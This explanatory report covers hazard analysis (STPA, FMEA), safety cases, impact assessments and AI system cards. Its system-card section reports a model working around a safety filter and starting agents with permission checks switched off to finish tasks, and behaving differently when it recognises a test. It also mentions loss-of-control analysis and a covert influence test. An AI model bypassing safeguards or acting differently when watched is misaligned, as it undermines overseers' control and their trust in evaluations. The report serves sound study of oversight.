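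- Reviewers must make their decision before they see the model's score.
- The editor on duty must see the current length of the queue and have the authority to change the threshold.
- A new threshold must also apply to comments that are already waiting, and must lapse after 24 hours unless an editor renews it.
- A separate check must hold any comment that contains a home address, whatever its toxicity score.
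- An editor must decide each appeal within a day and send the result to the reviewer.
- Every week, the editors must count the overturned rejections of comments that mention gay people and other frequently attacked groups.

Most of these requirements concern people and software outside the model, and some conflict. Raising the threshold shortens the queue (H1) but lets more abuse through (H2). STPA reveals this conflict, but the editors still have to decide how much extra abuse to accept in exchange for a faster debate.

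### Starting from the parts that fail

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in use since the 1940s, starts from the parts or steps that might fail. As *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) describes it, the analyst lists what each part has to do, the ways it could fail, and the effects and causes of each failure. The analyst then gives three scores from 1 to 10, for how severe the effect is, how likely the cause is, and how hard the failure would be to detect. Multiplying the scores gives the Risk Priority Number, and engineers deal with the failures with the highest numbers first.

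Suppose a small program on the news site removes emoji from each comment before the classifier reads it. An analyst examining this step might ask what happens if the program also deletes everything after the emoji. A comment that opens with a friendly greeting and a smiley but ends with a threat would then get a low score and appear at once. With a severity of 7, a likelihood of 4 and a detection score of 9, the Risk Priority Number is 252. An STPA team that draws the classifier as a single box could easily overlook this fault, but might find it by drawing the box in more detail. Leveson and Thomas also concede that control structures don't usually capture purely physical relationships, such as how a fire spreads.

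FMEA has more trouble when nothing breaks. If a big story doubles the number of comments one evening, the queue overflows even though the model is as accurate and the reviewers are as fast as usual, so an FMEA analyst has no failed part to record. An STPA team would look for this situation from the start, because it is hazard H1.

Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison, STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found, plus many more, at a much lower cost. This claim deserves some caution because they developed STPA and cite mainly workshop presentations. STPA and FMEA also have different uses. FMEA's scores are more helpful for deciding which of 40 software faults to fix first, because STPA doesn't estimate likelihood.

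### Trials on AI systems

In the summer of 2022, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies. The interviewer spent about five minutes introducing each method, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, then asked how they might apply to AI. The interviewees liked the structure of both. They noticed that FMEA doesn't prompt anyone to think about how people and software interact, and appreciated that STPA begins with people and their values. But many doubted their companies would adopt either method, which one product manager described as "so far from where our engineering culture is at".

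These were first impressions from people without expertise in safety engineering, so they show that the methods appeal to practitioners but not that the methods work. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, later tried both methods on software that turns written prompts into pictures. To prepare, they held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight people who had developed or evaluated such software. Rismani led the analysis, spending 10 to 12 hours on each method at each stage, and three co-authors gave feedback.

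| Stage | Failure modes (FMEA) | Unsafe control actions (STPA) |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the model with its filters | 14 | 16 |
| Use by an artist | 11 | 9 |

Both columns add up to 47, but the totals are a poor basis for comparing the methods because the lists were incomplete and the two kinds of item are hard to compare. The items themselves are more informative. With both methods, Rismani and colleagues found that a filter meant to remove foreign words from the training data might also remove new English words. Such words often come from marginalised groups, whose artists might then find the software less useful. Only STPA revealed that the team responsible for ethics might send its requirements for the filters to the product team too late. The FMEA went through the steps of filtering the data, which don't include messages between teams.

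Rismani and colleagues checked their findings against published research. This can confirm known problems, but it can't show whether a problem nobody has written about is a discovery or a mistake. They also point out that none of them had ten years of experience in safety engineering.

For *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani applied STPA to three systems: an alert for sepsis in premature babies, an automatic insulin pump, and text-to-image software again. The work produced nine control diagrams. Rismani compared the hazards with the literature and consulted experts, and the co-authors reviewed each analysis. The basic steps worked for all three systems, but some needed adapting. For example, the sepsis alert is supposed to advise doctors, but it in effect controls them if a hospital requires them to follow it. Another adaptation deals with models that change after the analysis, because retraining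 or new uses can outpace the safeguards.

More recently, researchers have applied STPA to frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose models. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies it to a published scenario and concludes that it can identify causes that less structured methods may miss.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, used public documents to construct an imaginary AI company that lets an AI agent write code for the company's internal systems. They analysed it with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) rather than failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) because FMEA is less suited to risks that come from interactions. They identified eight hazards and 22 unsafe control actions. One hazard is that the safeguards don't match the model's actual abilities.

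One of those actions is the company's safety team shutting down an agent too late, after it has done something harmful. The team might spot the problem in time but have to wait for approval, or the warning might reach the team late. Testing the agent alone could not reveal a slow approval procedure.

A large language model drafted about 250 loss scenarios for this analysis, and a separate instance of the model grouped them into 35 types. The researchers report that they verified the scenarios, but they had no records from a real company, so they could not check whether any of them happen in practice and did not rank the hazards. They recommend treating the scenario types as candidates, partly because a language model can skew which scenarios people consider.

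Carlucci and colleagues also used a method for finding problems caused by small, everyday changes. Staff might grant a few exceptions to the rules and remove alarms that rarely detect anything, while each reviewer has increasing amounts of code to check. Each change seems reasonable, but all of them result from the same pressure to work faster, so several safeguards can weaken together. A team that performs an STPA once and files the results away could miss this.

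### Claims, arguments and evidence

A hazard analysis yields a list of dangers and requirements, and someone then has to show that the finished system meets the requirements. In aviation and other industries, developers often do this with a safety case. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a defined environment. Developers usually start the safety case early, update it throughout the system's life and use it to seek a regulator's approval.

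The news site's main claim might be that its comment system is acceptably safe on days with up to 10,000 comments. Smaller claims, each with its own evidence, would support that claim.

| Claim | Evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The training comments resemble the site's own | Where the comments came from and how raters labelled them | Datasheet, and a sample of the site's comments |
| The model holds back few civil comments from any group | False positive rate for each group | Model card, and a test on the site's comments |
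| Reviewers clear the queue every day | Comments held and comments read | The site's records |
| Editors correct wrong rejections within a day | Appeals, decisions and dates | The site's records |

The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claims. For instance, if the model holds back no more than 500 comments a day and two reviewers read 250 each, no comment should wait more than a day. This reasoning fails at 20,000 comments, so the site needs a separate argument for nights with a big story.

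A datasheet or model card is therefore useful evidence for only some of the claims. McDermid and colleagues sketch a safety case in which an argument about the model supports an argument about the system, and the model has to meet requirements derived from the system. On the news site, reviewers can check 500 comments a day. The model holds back about 400 toxic comments on an ordinary day, which leaves room for about 100 of the 9,400 civil ones, so the false positive rate must not exceed 1.1%. The engineers can work out this limit before they read the model card.

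The people who write safety cases usually want approval, so they may look harder for supporting evidence than for problems. McDermid and colleagues see promise in a proposal to have a second team write a "risk case" against the system and to give regulators both documents.

### Upstream and downstream safety

McDermid and colleagues call traditional safety engineering "downstream" because it assesses a product where people use it. A humanoid robot in a care home has to limit its force when it touches frail people who may move unpredictably. If the same robot works in a factory, the people at risk are probably the maintenance staff, and the most important safeguard may be a way to switch off its autonomy before they approach. Developers of general-purpose models mostly do "upstream" safety. They test what a model can do, such as help with a cyberattack, largely without reference to a particular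 use.

The two approaches can give very different impressions of the same result. In upstream tests, attempts to make a model break its rules sometimes succeed tens of percent of the time, while downstream engineers may aim for fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours of operation. McDermid and colleagues don't conclude that the models are unacceptable, because acceptability depends on what people use them for, and upstream tests largely leave that out.

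The paper suggests that upstream tests could identify general kinds of failure for downstream engineers to investigate. For example, models often do worse on data unlike their training data. An engineer working on a self-driving car could then ask specifically whether a car trained on French roads would misread any German road signs. This is a sensible division of labour, but the paper describes it as a topic for research and doesn't test it.

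McDermid and colleagues are also sceptical of some safety arguments that other researchers have proposed for general-purpose models. One is that a model is safe because it is unable to cause a catastrophe. Part of the evidence is that testers tried and failed to make the model do something dangerous, so the argument depends on how skilled they were. Another is that a trustworthy AI adviser has judged the model safe, but the adviser and the model may share blind spots if they were trained on the same data.

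### Objections and replies

Two teams that analyse the same system will probably identify different hazards. Carlucci and colleagues accept this, but reply that the methods make the analysts' judgments visible so that others can check them. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, offers a formal structure for loss scenarios, partly to guide beginners who get stuck and partly to reveal gaps. This structure should help with gaps in the later steps, but it can't supply a loss that nobody thought of in the first step. If no one at the news site considers what gay readers might lose, even a thorough analysis could leave them out. Inviting some commenters to the first meeting would be an easy remedy.

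Choosing the system's boundary causes similar trouble. Some of Rismani and colleagues' interviewees asked how anyone could draw a control structure for environmental harm. Leveson and Thomas recommend including whatever the designers have some control over, and losses can still occur outside that boundary. This works for pollution from a factory but helps less when people object to a system's purpose. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that either method could make software that classifies people by gender only marginally safer, and could not address the concern that nobody should automate such judgments. Amsterdam's advisory council objected to Smart Check in this way.

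Hazard analysis takes less time than one might expect, at least for simple systems. Six analyses took 10 to 12 hours each, not counting the workshops and interviews. The insulin analysis took longer to prepare, with monthly meetings over eight months. A news site with three controllers could probably finish a useful first version in a few days. At large companies, incentives are another obstacle. The interviewees said that these companies reward product teams for launching products, and that the teams may see this work as a delay.

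General-purpose models are the hardest case. The interviewees wondered how either method could work for a model with no defined use, or with many. McDermid and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with an electric motor that a carmaker might fit to each wheel or only at the back. Analysing the motor for every possible arrangement was more complex than analysing one car. *From Silos to Systems* narrows the analysis from any use of a text-to-image program to making and sharing a particular storyboard, and Carlucci and colleagues likewise chose one use of a coding agent. This works for whoever runs that system, but the model's developer still has thousands of uses that nobody has analysed. The developer can at least analyse its own release process and tell customers which assumptions they need to check.

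The most serious objection is that nobody has shown that these methods reduce harm from AI. The interviewees wanted concrete evidence before trying STPA, and the AI studies since then have counted hazards rather than accidents. Rismani and colleagues reply that safety engineering has greatly reduced accidents in fields such as aerospace and medical devices. But they add that new regulations and changes within companies accompanied its adoption, so it is hard to tell how much the methods contributed.

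Leveson and Thomas mention a better kind of test, in which analysts study a system without knowing that it has already had an accident. They report that in some of these comparisons, only STPA found the cause. Researchers could do the same for AI by giving several teams the plans for Google's eye screening system from before nurses in Thailand first used it. Each team would use a different method, and the researchers would count how many predicted the rejected images, the slow internet and the long journeys to another clinic.

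## Impact assessments and what the law asks to be documented

An impact assessment is a structured review of how a planned use of an AI system could affect people. Like a hazard analysis, it should happen before the system goes live, but it is usually a questionnaire that officials or managers can complete without training in safety engineering. Canada requires one for many federal systems, and the EU's AI Act has a similar requirement.

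Each assessment covers one use of a system. Bogucka and colleagues, who tested the one-page impact card, describe a use by its purpose, the capability it relies on, the organisation that deploys it, the people it affects and the field it belongs to. On the hypothetical news site, the purpose is to keep abuse out of debates, the capability is scoring text, the deployer is the publisher, the affected people are the commenters, and the field is news. If a recruitment agency used the same classifier to score job applicants' old posts, only the capability would stay the same, so the agency would need a new impact assessment even though the classifier's model card would still apply.

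Organisations with no legal duty to assess impacts can follow ISO/IEC 42005, a 2025 international standard. It gives guidance on how to run an assessment and what to record, including the setting in which the system will operate, the people it could affect and foreseeable misuse.

### Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

Since April 2020, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has required federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for new systems that make or support decisions about clients, such as whether to grant a benefit or a visa. The requirement applies even if an officer makes the final decision, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. Systems that run only in a test environment are exempt.

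A department fills in the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, and publishes the second version. The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, the steps the department takes to manage the risk (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*). The sample questions below are shortened from the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025).

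| Part | Questions | Maximum score | Sample question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | Is the project under intense public scrutiny? |
| System | 9 | 17 | Is there a non-automated alternative if the system is down for a long time? |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | Will the algorithm be a trade secret? |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | Does the decision concern health, benefits, immigration or another listed area? |
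| Impact | 20 | 52 | Can the effects of the decision be reversed? |
| Data | 16 | 55 | Is the training data representative of the clients? |
| Consultations (mitigation) | 4 | 10 | Did the department consult the clients whom the system will affect most? |
| Other mitigation | 37 | 67 | Does the department log each time a person overrides the system? |

The 25 risk questions on the algorithm and the data cover similar topics to a model card and a datasheet. Most of the other risk questions concern the department and its clients. For example, officials must state whether the people who use the system and those who developed it work in different parts of the organisation, and what could happen to someone the system wrongly includes or overlooks.

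### From answers to a level

The points from the six risk parts add up to a raw impact score of at most 169. The mitigation score can reach 77. If a department gets at least 80% of the mitigation points, it deducts 15% from its raw impact score. Otherwise the raw score does not change. The result, as a percentage of 169, determines which of four impact levels applies.

The level in turn determines what the department must do. The table gives some of the requirements in the directive's 2023 text.

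| Level | Score | Final decision | Peer review | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (little or no impact) | 0–25% | The system may decide alone | None | None |
| II (moderate) | 26–50% | The system may decide alone | One expert | None |
| III (high) | 51–75% | A human must decide | One expert | Deputy head, the department's top official |
| IV (very high) | 76–100% | A human must decide | Two experts | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

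Suppose a department wants to use a model to sort applications for a disability benefit and refuse the weakest ones. In this invented example, the system scores 12 points for the project, 8 for the system, 9 for the algorithm, 6 for the decision, 30 for impact and 27 for data. These add up to a raw impact score of 92, which is 54% of 169 and puts the system at Level III.

The department needs 62 of the 77 mitigation points to earn the deduction. With 61 points, the system stays at Level III, and an officer has to make every final decision. With 62, its score falls to 92 × 0.85 = 78.2, or 46%, which puts it at Level II, where it may refuse people by itself. Some of the points are for fairly modest steps, such as publishing the process for testing data for bias. The deduction changes the level only when the raw score is near a boundary. A system with a raw score of 60% would stay at Level III,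 because 85% of 60% is still 51%.

The arithmetic has other odd consequences. A department that consults nobody can still earn the deduction, because the remaining mitigation questions are worth 67 points. A system with the highest possible scores for decision and impact, 60 points in total, would reach only 36%, or Level II, if it scored nothing elsewhere. That is an extreme case, but it shows that grave and irreversible effects on people don't guarantee a high level. In the hazard analyses in the previous section, a low score for data would not offset a severe loss in this way.

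Officials who don't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, since a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but on risk questions it can make a system look safer because the department knows little about it. The 2025 wording reduces this problem for a few questions. For instance, officials can answer "Unsure" when asked whether the training data is biased, but must explain why.

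The Government of Canada amended the directive in June 2025. A draft from the previous autumn, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the main differences between the levels but extended the requirement for a senior official's approval to Levels I and II. It also required departments to record complaints, unexpected effects and human overrides, and use these records to correct problems. According to the government's *Progress on AI in government*, the final amendments strengthened senior accountability, testing and monitoring.

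### Completed assessments

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* includes an assessment of a machine learning system for managing employment insurance work. The system had a raw impact score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29, which put it at Level I, so the department didn't need peer review or have to notify clients. According to the assessment, officers recalculate a claim if the client asks about the file, and another branch reviews certain contentious issues. A model card would not include these facts, which matter to someone whose payment is wrong.

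That department used an older version of the questionnaire, so its scores can't be compared with current ones. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that the team in charge calls the assessment a work in progress and has changed the scoring.

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada had published seven assessments by December 2023, according to its *CIMM* (2023). One covers a system that sorts temporary visa applications from overseas. The department rated the system at Level II, where the directive doesn't require a human to make the final decision, although a department can choose to have a human make it.

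Publication was a weak point for years. *Law at the Speed of AI*, a 2026 paper on legal controls for AI agents, notes that amendments in 2023 required departments to publish the assessment and any peer review findings before launch. In the consultation before those amendments, people inside and outside government asked for better assessments that were easier to find, stronger oversight, and a check on whether the existing requirements worked. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Phase 1 of Stakeholder Engagement on the 3rd Review of the DADM* lists these requests as matters for future reviews.

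Information can also disappear after an assessment is complete. In November 2025 the government published a register of its AI systems, which it assembled partly from completed assessments. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 entries, from 42 departments and agencies, and found that 86% of the systems were for internal use. The entries described what the tools could do and who had built them, but largely left out staff training, uncertainty and the judgment employees must exercise. The assessment includes questions on several of these matters, such as whether staff learn about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily.

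Das and colleagues studied the register's wording, not the systems, so departments may train their staff well without saying so in the register. The number of entries also isn't the number of missing assessments, because many internal tools make no decision about a client. The government published this early version of the register to get feedback.

*Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023) gives preliminary evidence that completing an impact assessment could change how people see a system's risks. In the study, 38 university students answered questions before and after working in teams, each of which completed one of three existing assessments for an imaginary generative AI system. The students also doubted whether the forms were good at foreseeing harm. This is weak evidence about government departments, because students, unlike officials, have no launch date to meet or programme to defend.

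### How the EU AI Act divides the work

The AI Act divides documentation among the maker of a general-purpose model, the provider who builds or sells an AI system, and the deployer who uses that system.

| Who writes it | Provision | Main contents | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model maker | Article 53, Annex XI | Design, training, data, energy use and test results | EU and national authorities, on request |
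| Model maker | Article 53, Annex XII | Intended tasks, acceptable uses, input limits, data sources and how to integrate the model | Companies that build on the model |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Articles 9 and 11, Annex IV | Risk management, system design, tests and human oversight | Authorities, on request |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Article 13 | Instructions for use | Deployers |
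| Some deployers of high-risk systems | Article 27 | Fundamental rights impact assessment | A national authority |

Makers of the most powerful models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk", must also evaluate and reduce those risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 gives model makers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Its standard documentation form marks whether each item is for the authorities or for companies that build on the model. Under the Code's safety chapter, developers start their assessment from the model, but should also consider the software into which others may build it, as far as they can foresee it.

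The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems are closer to a system-level assessment. The Act lists high-risk uses in areas such as hiring, education, credit, public benefits, policing and border control. Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life, including those from foreseeable misuse. Annex IV requires documentation of the system's accuracy for specific groups of people and, where relevant, "datasheets" on the training data. Documents about components therefore become part of a larger file about the system.

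The list doesn't include comment moderation, so the news site would not have to produce any of the high-risk documents, no matter how long its queue grew.

Article 27 covers what only a deployer can describe. Before first using the system, the deployer must set out:

- the process in which it will use the system
- how long and how often it will do so
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect
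- the specific harms those groups might suffer
- how humans will oversee the system
- what the deployer will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain

The duty to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights applies mainly to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to evaluate people's credit or price their life and health insurance. A supermarket that uses AI to choose which cashiers to hire would be using a high-risk system, but would normally not have to do this assessment.

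### Tracing one hiring tool

Suppose a city buys a tool that ranks job applications. A software company built the tool on another firm's large language model. The model's developer has found in its own tests that the model gives lower ratings to people with a gap in their employment, such as parents who stayed home with young children.

This finding may not reach the companies that build on the model. The firm's documentation for the authorities has to include test results, but Annex XII, which lists what the firm must give those companies, doesn't include them. Article 53 does require the firm to give the companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, so a conscientious firm would mention the problem, although it may protect its trade secrets. Makers of free and open-source models are exempt from both sets of documents unless the model poses systemic risk.

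Two measures reduce the loss. Firms that sign the Code promise to answer requests for further information, normally within 14 days, although the software company has to know what to ask for. The Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs.

At the second handover, the city receives instructions for use but not the full technical file. The instructions must cover the tool's accuracy, the known circumstances in which it could cause harm and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. The software company can't include risks it doesn't know about. For example, if 4,000 people apply for summer jobs and one employee has two days to check the rankings, that employee will probably accept most of them. Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through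 design or technical information, which excludes a shortage of staff at city hall.

The city knows about the 4,000 applications, so its own assessment is the natural place to record the problem. But Article 27 lets a deployer rely on an earlier assessment of a similar case, including one by the provider. This saves work when the cases really are alike. It could also lead to the kind of copying that Rao and colleagues found in the risk sections of model cards.

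Sometimes the chain has no documents. For example, a busy employee might paste the applications into an ordinary chatbot and ask for the best ten. Under Article 25, an organisation that repurposes a general-purpose system for a high-risk use can become its provider, with all of a provider's duties. The city might not know this had happened.

Deployers must also monitor a high-risk system and report risks and serious incidents back to the provider. The software company has no similar general duty to tell the model maker about ordinary errors, so the maker may never learn how its model treated parents.

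Much of this chain is recent. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Makers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The 2024 text set August 2026 as the start for most high-risk uses and August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates, to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so readers can no longer rely on the 2024 text for when the high-risk duties begin.

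### American rules for frontier developers and hospital software

US state laws require a different kind of document. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours for these reports, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, beginning in 2028.

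These laws cover the developer's organisation as well as the model's parameters. SB 53, for example, also covers catastrophic risks from a developer's internal use of its own models. But the laws don't extend to deployment. California's definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. A biased hiring tool in one city would fall far below that threshold, and the city would have no duty to document anything under these laws.

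Since January 2025, a federal rule has required developers of certified patient-record software to show users 31 "source attributes" for the predictive tools they supply. In effect, this puts a model card inside the software that doctors and nurses already use. The attributes include the tool's purpose, its inputs, unsuitable uses, how relevant the training data is to the intended setting, and the results of outside validation.

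Such a display could have helped hospitals that adopted the first Epic Sepsis Model to ask about outside tests before relying on its alerts. But the rule doesn't require developers to obtain those tests. If information about them is missing, the software only has to show that it is missing. Hospitals also still have to work out how many false alarms a ward can handle. The requirement has been in doubt since December 2025, when the US health department proposed removing it as part of a wider plan to reduce the burden on software developers.

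### Self-assessment by the people who know the setting

The organisation that wants to use a system is usually the one that assesses it. A Canadian department answers the assessment questions and calculates the score itself, and in the disability example it would have good reason to look for one more mitigation point. Peer review provides some protection, but the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* requires it only from Level II. A department that understates the risk enough to reach Level I therefore avoids the reviewers who might have noticed.

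Winecoff and Bogen (2024), in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, reviewed 37 proposed documentation frameworks and 21 empirical studies, and found limited direct evidence that documentation improves how organisations govern AI. Eight of the frameworks are for whole systems. The papers that proposed seven of these showed only that someone could fill in the documents, and the paper that proposed the eighth reported no evaluation. Documents about whole systems cover more of what matters than model cards do, but they are no better tested.

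The argument for placing a duty on deployers is that they have facts nobody else has. Canada's assessment includes questions about several of the problems described in earlier sections.

| Question for the deployer | Where the answer would have mattered |
|---|---|
| Is there a non-automated alternative if the system is down? | Thai clinics with slow internet connections |
| What happens to people whom the system wrongly includes or overlooks? | Patients who had to travel because the model rejected their eye images |
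| Do staff learn about automation bias? | Physicians who relied on a language model's wrong answers |
| Can clients challenge a decision? | Commenters whose posts the news site's reviewers wrongly rejected |

A model maker could not answer any of these questions for every customer, so it is sensible to leave them to deployers. Many deployers will answer badly, but otherwise nobody would have to answer them. Journalists, courts and affected people can also compare written answers with what happened later.

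A questionnaire would probably have missed the bias in Amsterdam's Smart Check. The city could have given good answers to many of Canada's mitigation questions, yet the model turned out to be biased in the live trial. Canada's 2024 draft defines production in a way that can include a trial affecting real clients, so a department would have to publish its assessment before such a trial and revise it if the results led to changes in how the system worked.

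## System cards published by AI developers

A city that buys a hiring tool can assess its own use of the tool, but it depends on others for facts about the language model inside it. Developers of the most capable models publish many of these facts in system cards, some of which are more than 200 pages long. The term "system card" has had several meanings since 2022.

### From Instagram's feed to frontier models

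In February 2022 Meta published a pilot system card for the software that ranks posts in Instagram's feed. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea of a system card to Meta's argument that risk arises across data, model and product together, so a card about the model alone is not enough. The paper counts 22 Meta cards for Facebook and Instagram. Meta wrote these for general users, and they cover the signals that affect what people see and the settings they can change. They might help someone who wants fewer videos from strangers, but they don't estimate how likely the systems are to harm anyone.

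Furkan Gursoy and Ioannis Kakadiaris proposed a stricter document in *System Cards for AI-Based Decision-Making for Public Policy* (2022). Their card would present the results of a formal audit against 56 criteria, arranged in a grid with four rows (data, model, code and the whole system) and four columns (development, assessment, mitigation and assurance). A welfare system like Amsterdam's Smart Check could do well on the data criteria and badly on those for the whole system, and the public would see both results.

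OpenAI used the term "system card" differently. Its April 2022 document on the image generator DALL-E 2 drew on model cards and system cards, and described the model's biases as well as the filters and access limits around it. The GPT-4 System Card of March 2023 focused on dangerous abilities and what OpenAI had done about them. More than 50 outside experts had tried to get harmful answers from the model, and OpenAI compared an early version with the one it released. The "system" included usage policies and monitoring for abuse, but not a customer's staff or procedures.

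Microsoft publishes similar information as Transparency Notes, and Google mostly as model cards. Sidhpurwala and colleagues, who work at the software company Red Hat, warn that without a standard, buyers will struggle to compare products. They propose a "Hazard-Aware System Card" containing an overview with intended uses, details of the model and data, test results, and known limits and biases. They would add a running record of safety flaws, each with an identifier, as security flaws in ordinary software already have.

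Suppose the developer of a toxicity classifier learns that the model overreacts to the word "gay". If the developer published a record of the flaw and the version that fixes it, every news site that uses the classifier could look it up. Such a record would work well for a fault that many customers share, but would help less with a problem at one newspaper, such as a backlog of comments.

### Reward Reports for systems that keep learning

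A system card describes a system at one moment, which is a problem if the system learns from its users and changes how they behave. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues designed a different document for such systems in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Designers record what the system is optimising, why they chose that goal, what effects they expect and who can ask for a change. After deployment, they update the report with what actually happened.

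For example, the hypothetical news site might retrain its classifier every month on its reviewers' decisions. If tired reviewers reject whatever has a high score, the next model will learn to repeat its predecessor's mistakes. Each month's model card could still show high accuracy, because the test labels come from the same reviewers. In a Reward Report, the engineers would have written down at the start that they expected fewer successful appeals. If successful appeals rose instead, they would know that their expectation was wrong.

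### What Anthropic tested before releasing Claude Fable 5.1

Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. Both names refer to one model with a single set of parameters. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block some requests about biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 is for vetted users and has more permissive safeguards. The seven chapters of results fill 192 pages, which are grouped in the table by what Anthropic tested.

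| What Anthropic tested | Pages | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 152–170 | 79–89% | Coding, chemistry, honesty, willingness to help with attacks |
| The model with safeguards or product software | 17–35 | 9–18% | Cybersecurity filters, hidden instructions on web pages |
| People using the model | About 5 | 3% | Experts' trials in biology and chemistry, use by Anthropic's staff |
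| Effects after release | 0 | 0% | None |

The counts are approximate. The ranges come from an 18-page chapter on harmful requests, sensitive topics and bias. Anthropic ran some of that chapter's tests on the model alone and others on claude.ai, its chatbot website. The first row also includes pages on Anthropic's procedures and training data.

Much of the first row has little to do with risks to the public. Forty pages are about how well the model does various kinds of work, and another 27 are about its welfare, such as how it rates its circumstances. The longest chapter, at 49 pages, is about alignment.

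Readers need to check which configuration each result describes. Anthropic introduces Mythos 5.1 as a product with more permissive safeguards, but defines it as having no safeguards when explaining its tests. A laboratory with access to Mythos 5.1 is therefore using a slightly different configuration from the one Anthropic tested under that name.

Safeguards can also make a product less useful. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a blog post about the release, examines Anthropic's scores on Terminal-Bench, which tests computer work done through typed commands. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 because its cybersecurity filters interfered with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

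When the filters are triggered, another model can take over the task. According to paddo, every successful attack in the card's tests was against this substitute model. A test of the main model alone would miss this interaction, because the weak point is in a model that users reach only when the filters work.

The instructions a company gives the model before each conversation also affect how it responds. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. It did better on claude.ai, where Anthropic includes safety instructions. A company that builds its own service on the model has to write its own instructions, so it can't assume the model will do as well there.

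### Evidence from people who used the model

Before releasing Mythos 5.1, Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of the model. In fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses, the model took actions such as working around a safety filter or starting other agents with their permission checks switched off. Anthropic found that it did so to finish the user's task and not for any goal of its own. Even at this low rate, a service that produces ten million responses a day could have almost 1,000 such cases daily.

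In another test, Anthropic measured how well a version of the model with reduced safety training could run a covert influence campaign on simulated people. The model scored within the range that Anthropic associates with a higher level of risk, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets weren't real. This caution seems right, given that the simulated patients in the Oxford trial of medical advice behaved very differently from real participants.

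The November 2026 card for the next version describes a trial with teams of experts. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results. Of the 32 participants in two scientific scenarios, 27 said they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. But no team's report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The teams also had serious practical problems, which Anthropic traced to particular products and tools and not necessarily to the model's abilities.

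People are poor judges of what they could have done without a tool, so the figure of 27 is weak evidence of how much the model helped. The practical problems are more useful for assessing the whole system, because Anthropic could find them only by watching people work with the product.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses an audit in which Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and to let this affect a substantive choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic did little to estimate how this changed the model's behaviour. If the model behaved better because it suspected a test, the audit would make it look safer than it is in use.

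A card that comes out on release day can't describe the effects of that release. It could report what happened after the previous release, such as complaints, misuse and harm to users, but none of the seven chapters in the Fable 5.1 card is about that. Earlier events do influence Anthropic's conclusions. In the same card, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because Claude models had broken into real systems during tests.

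### OpenAI's cards for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) appeared two days after Anthropic's and has a similar emphasis. It covers harmful requests, health, false statements, alignment and severe risks. Another 28 pages cover monitorability, which is how well people or software can detect misbehaviour from what a model writes and does.

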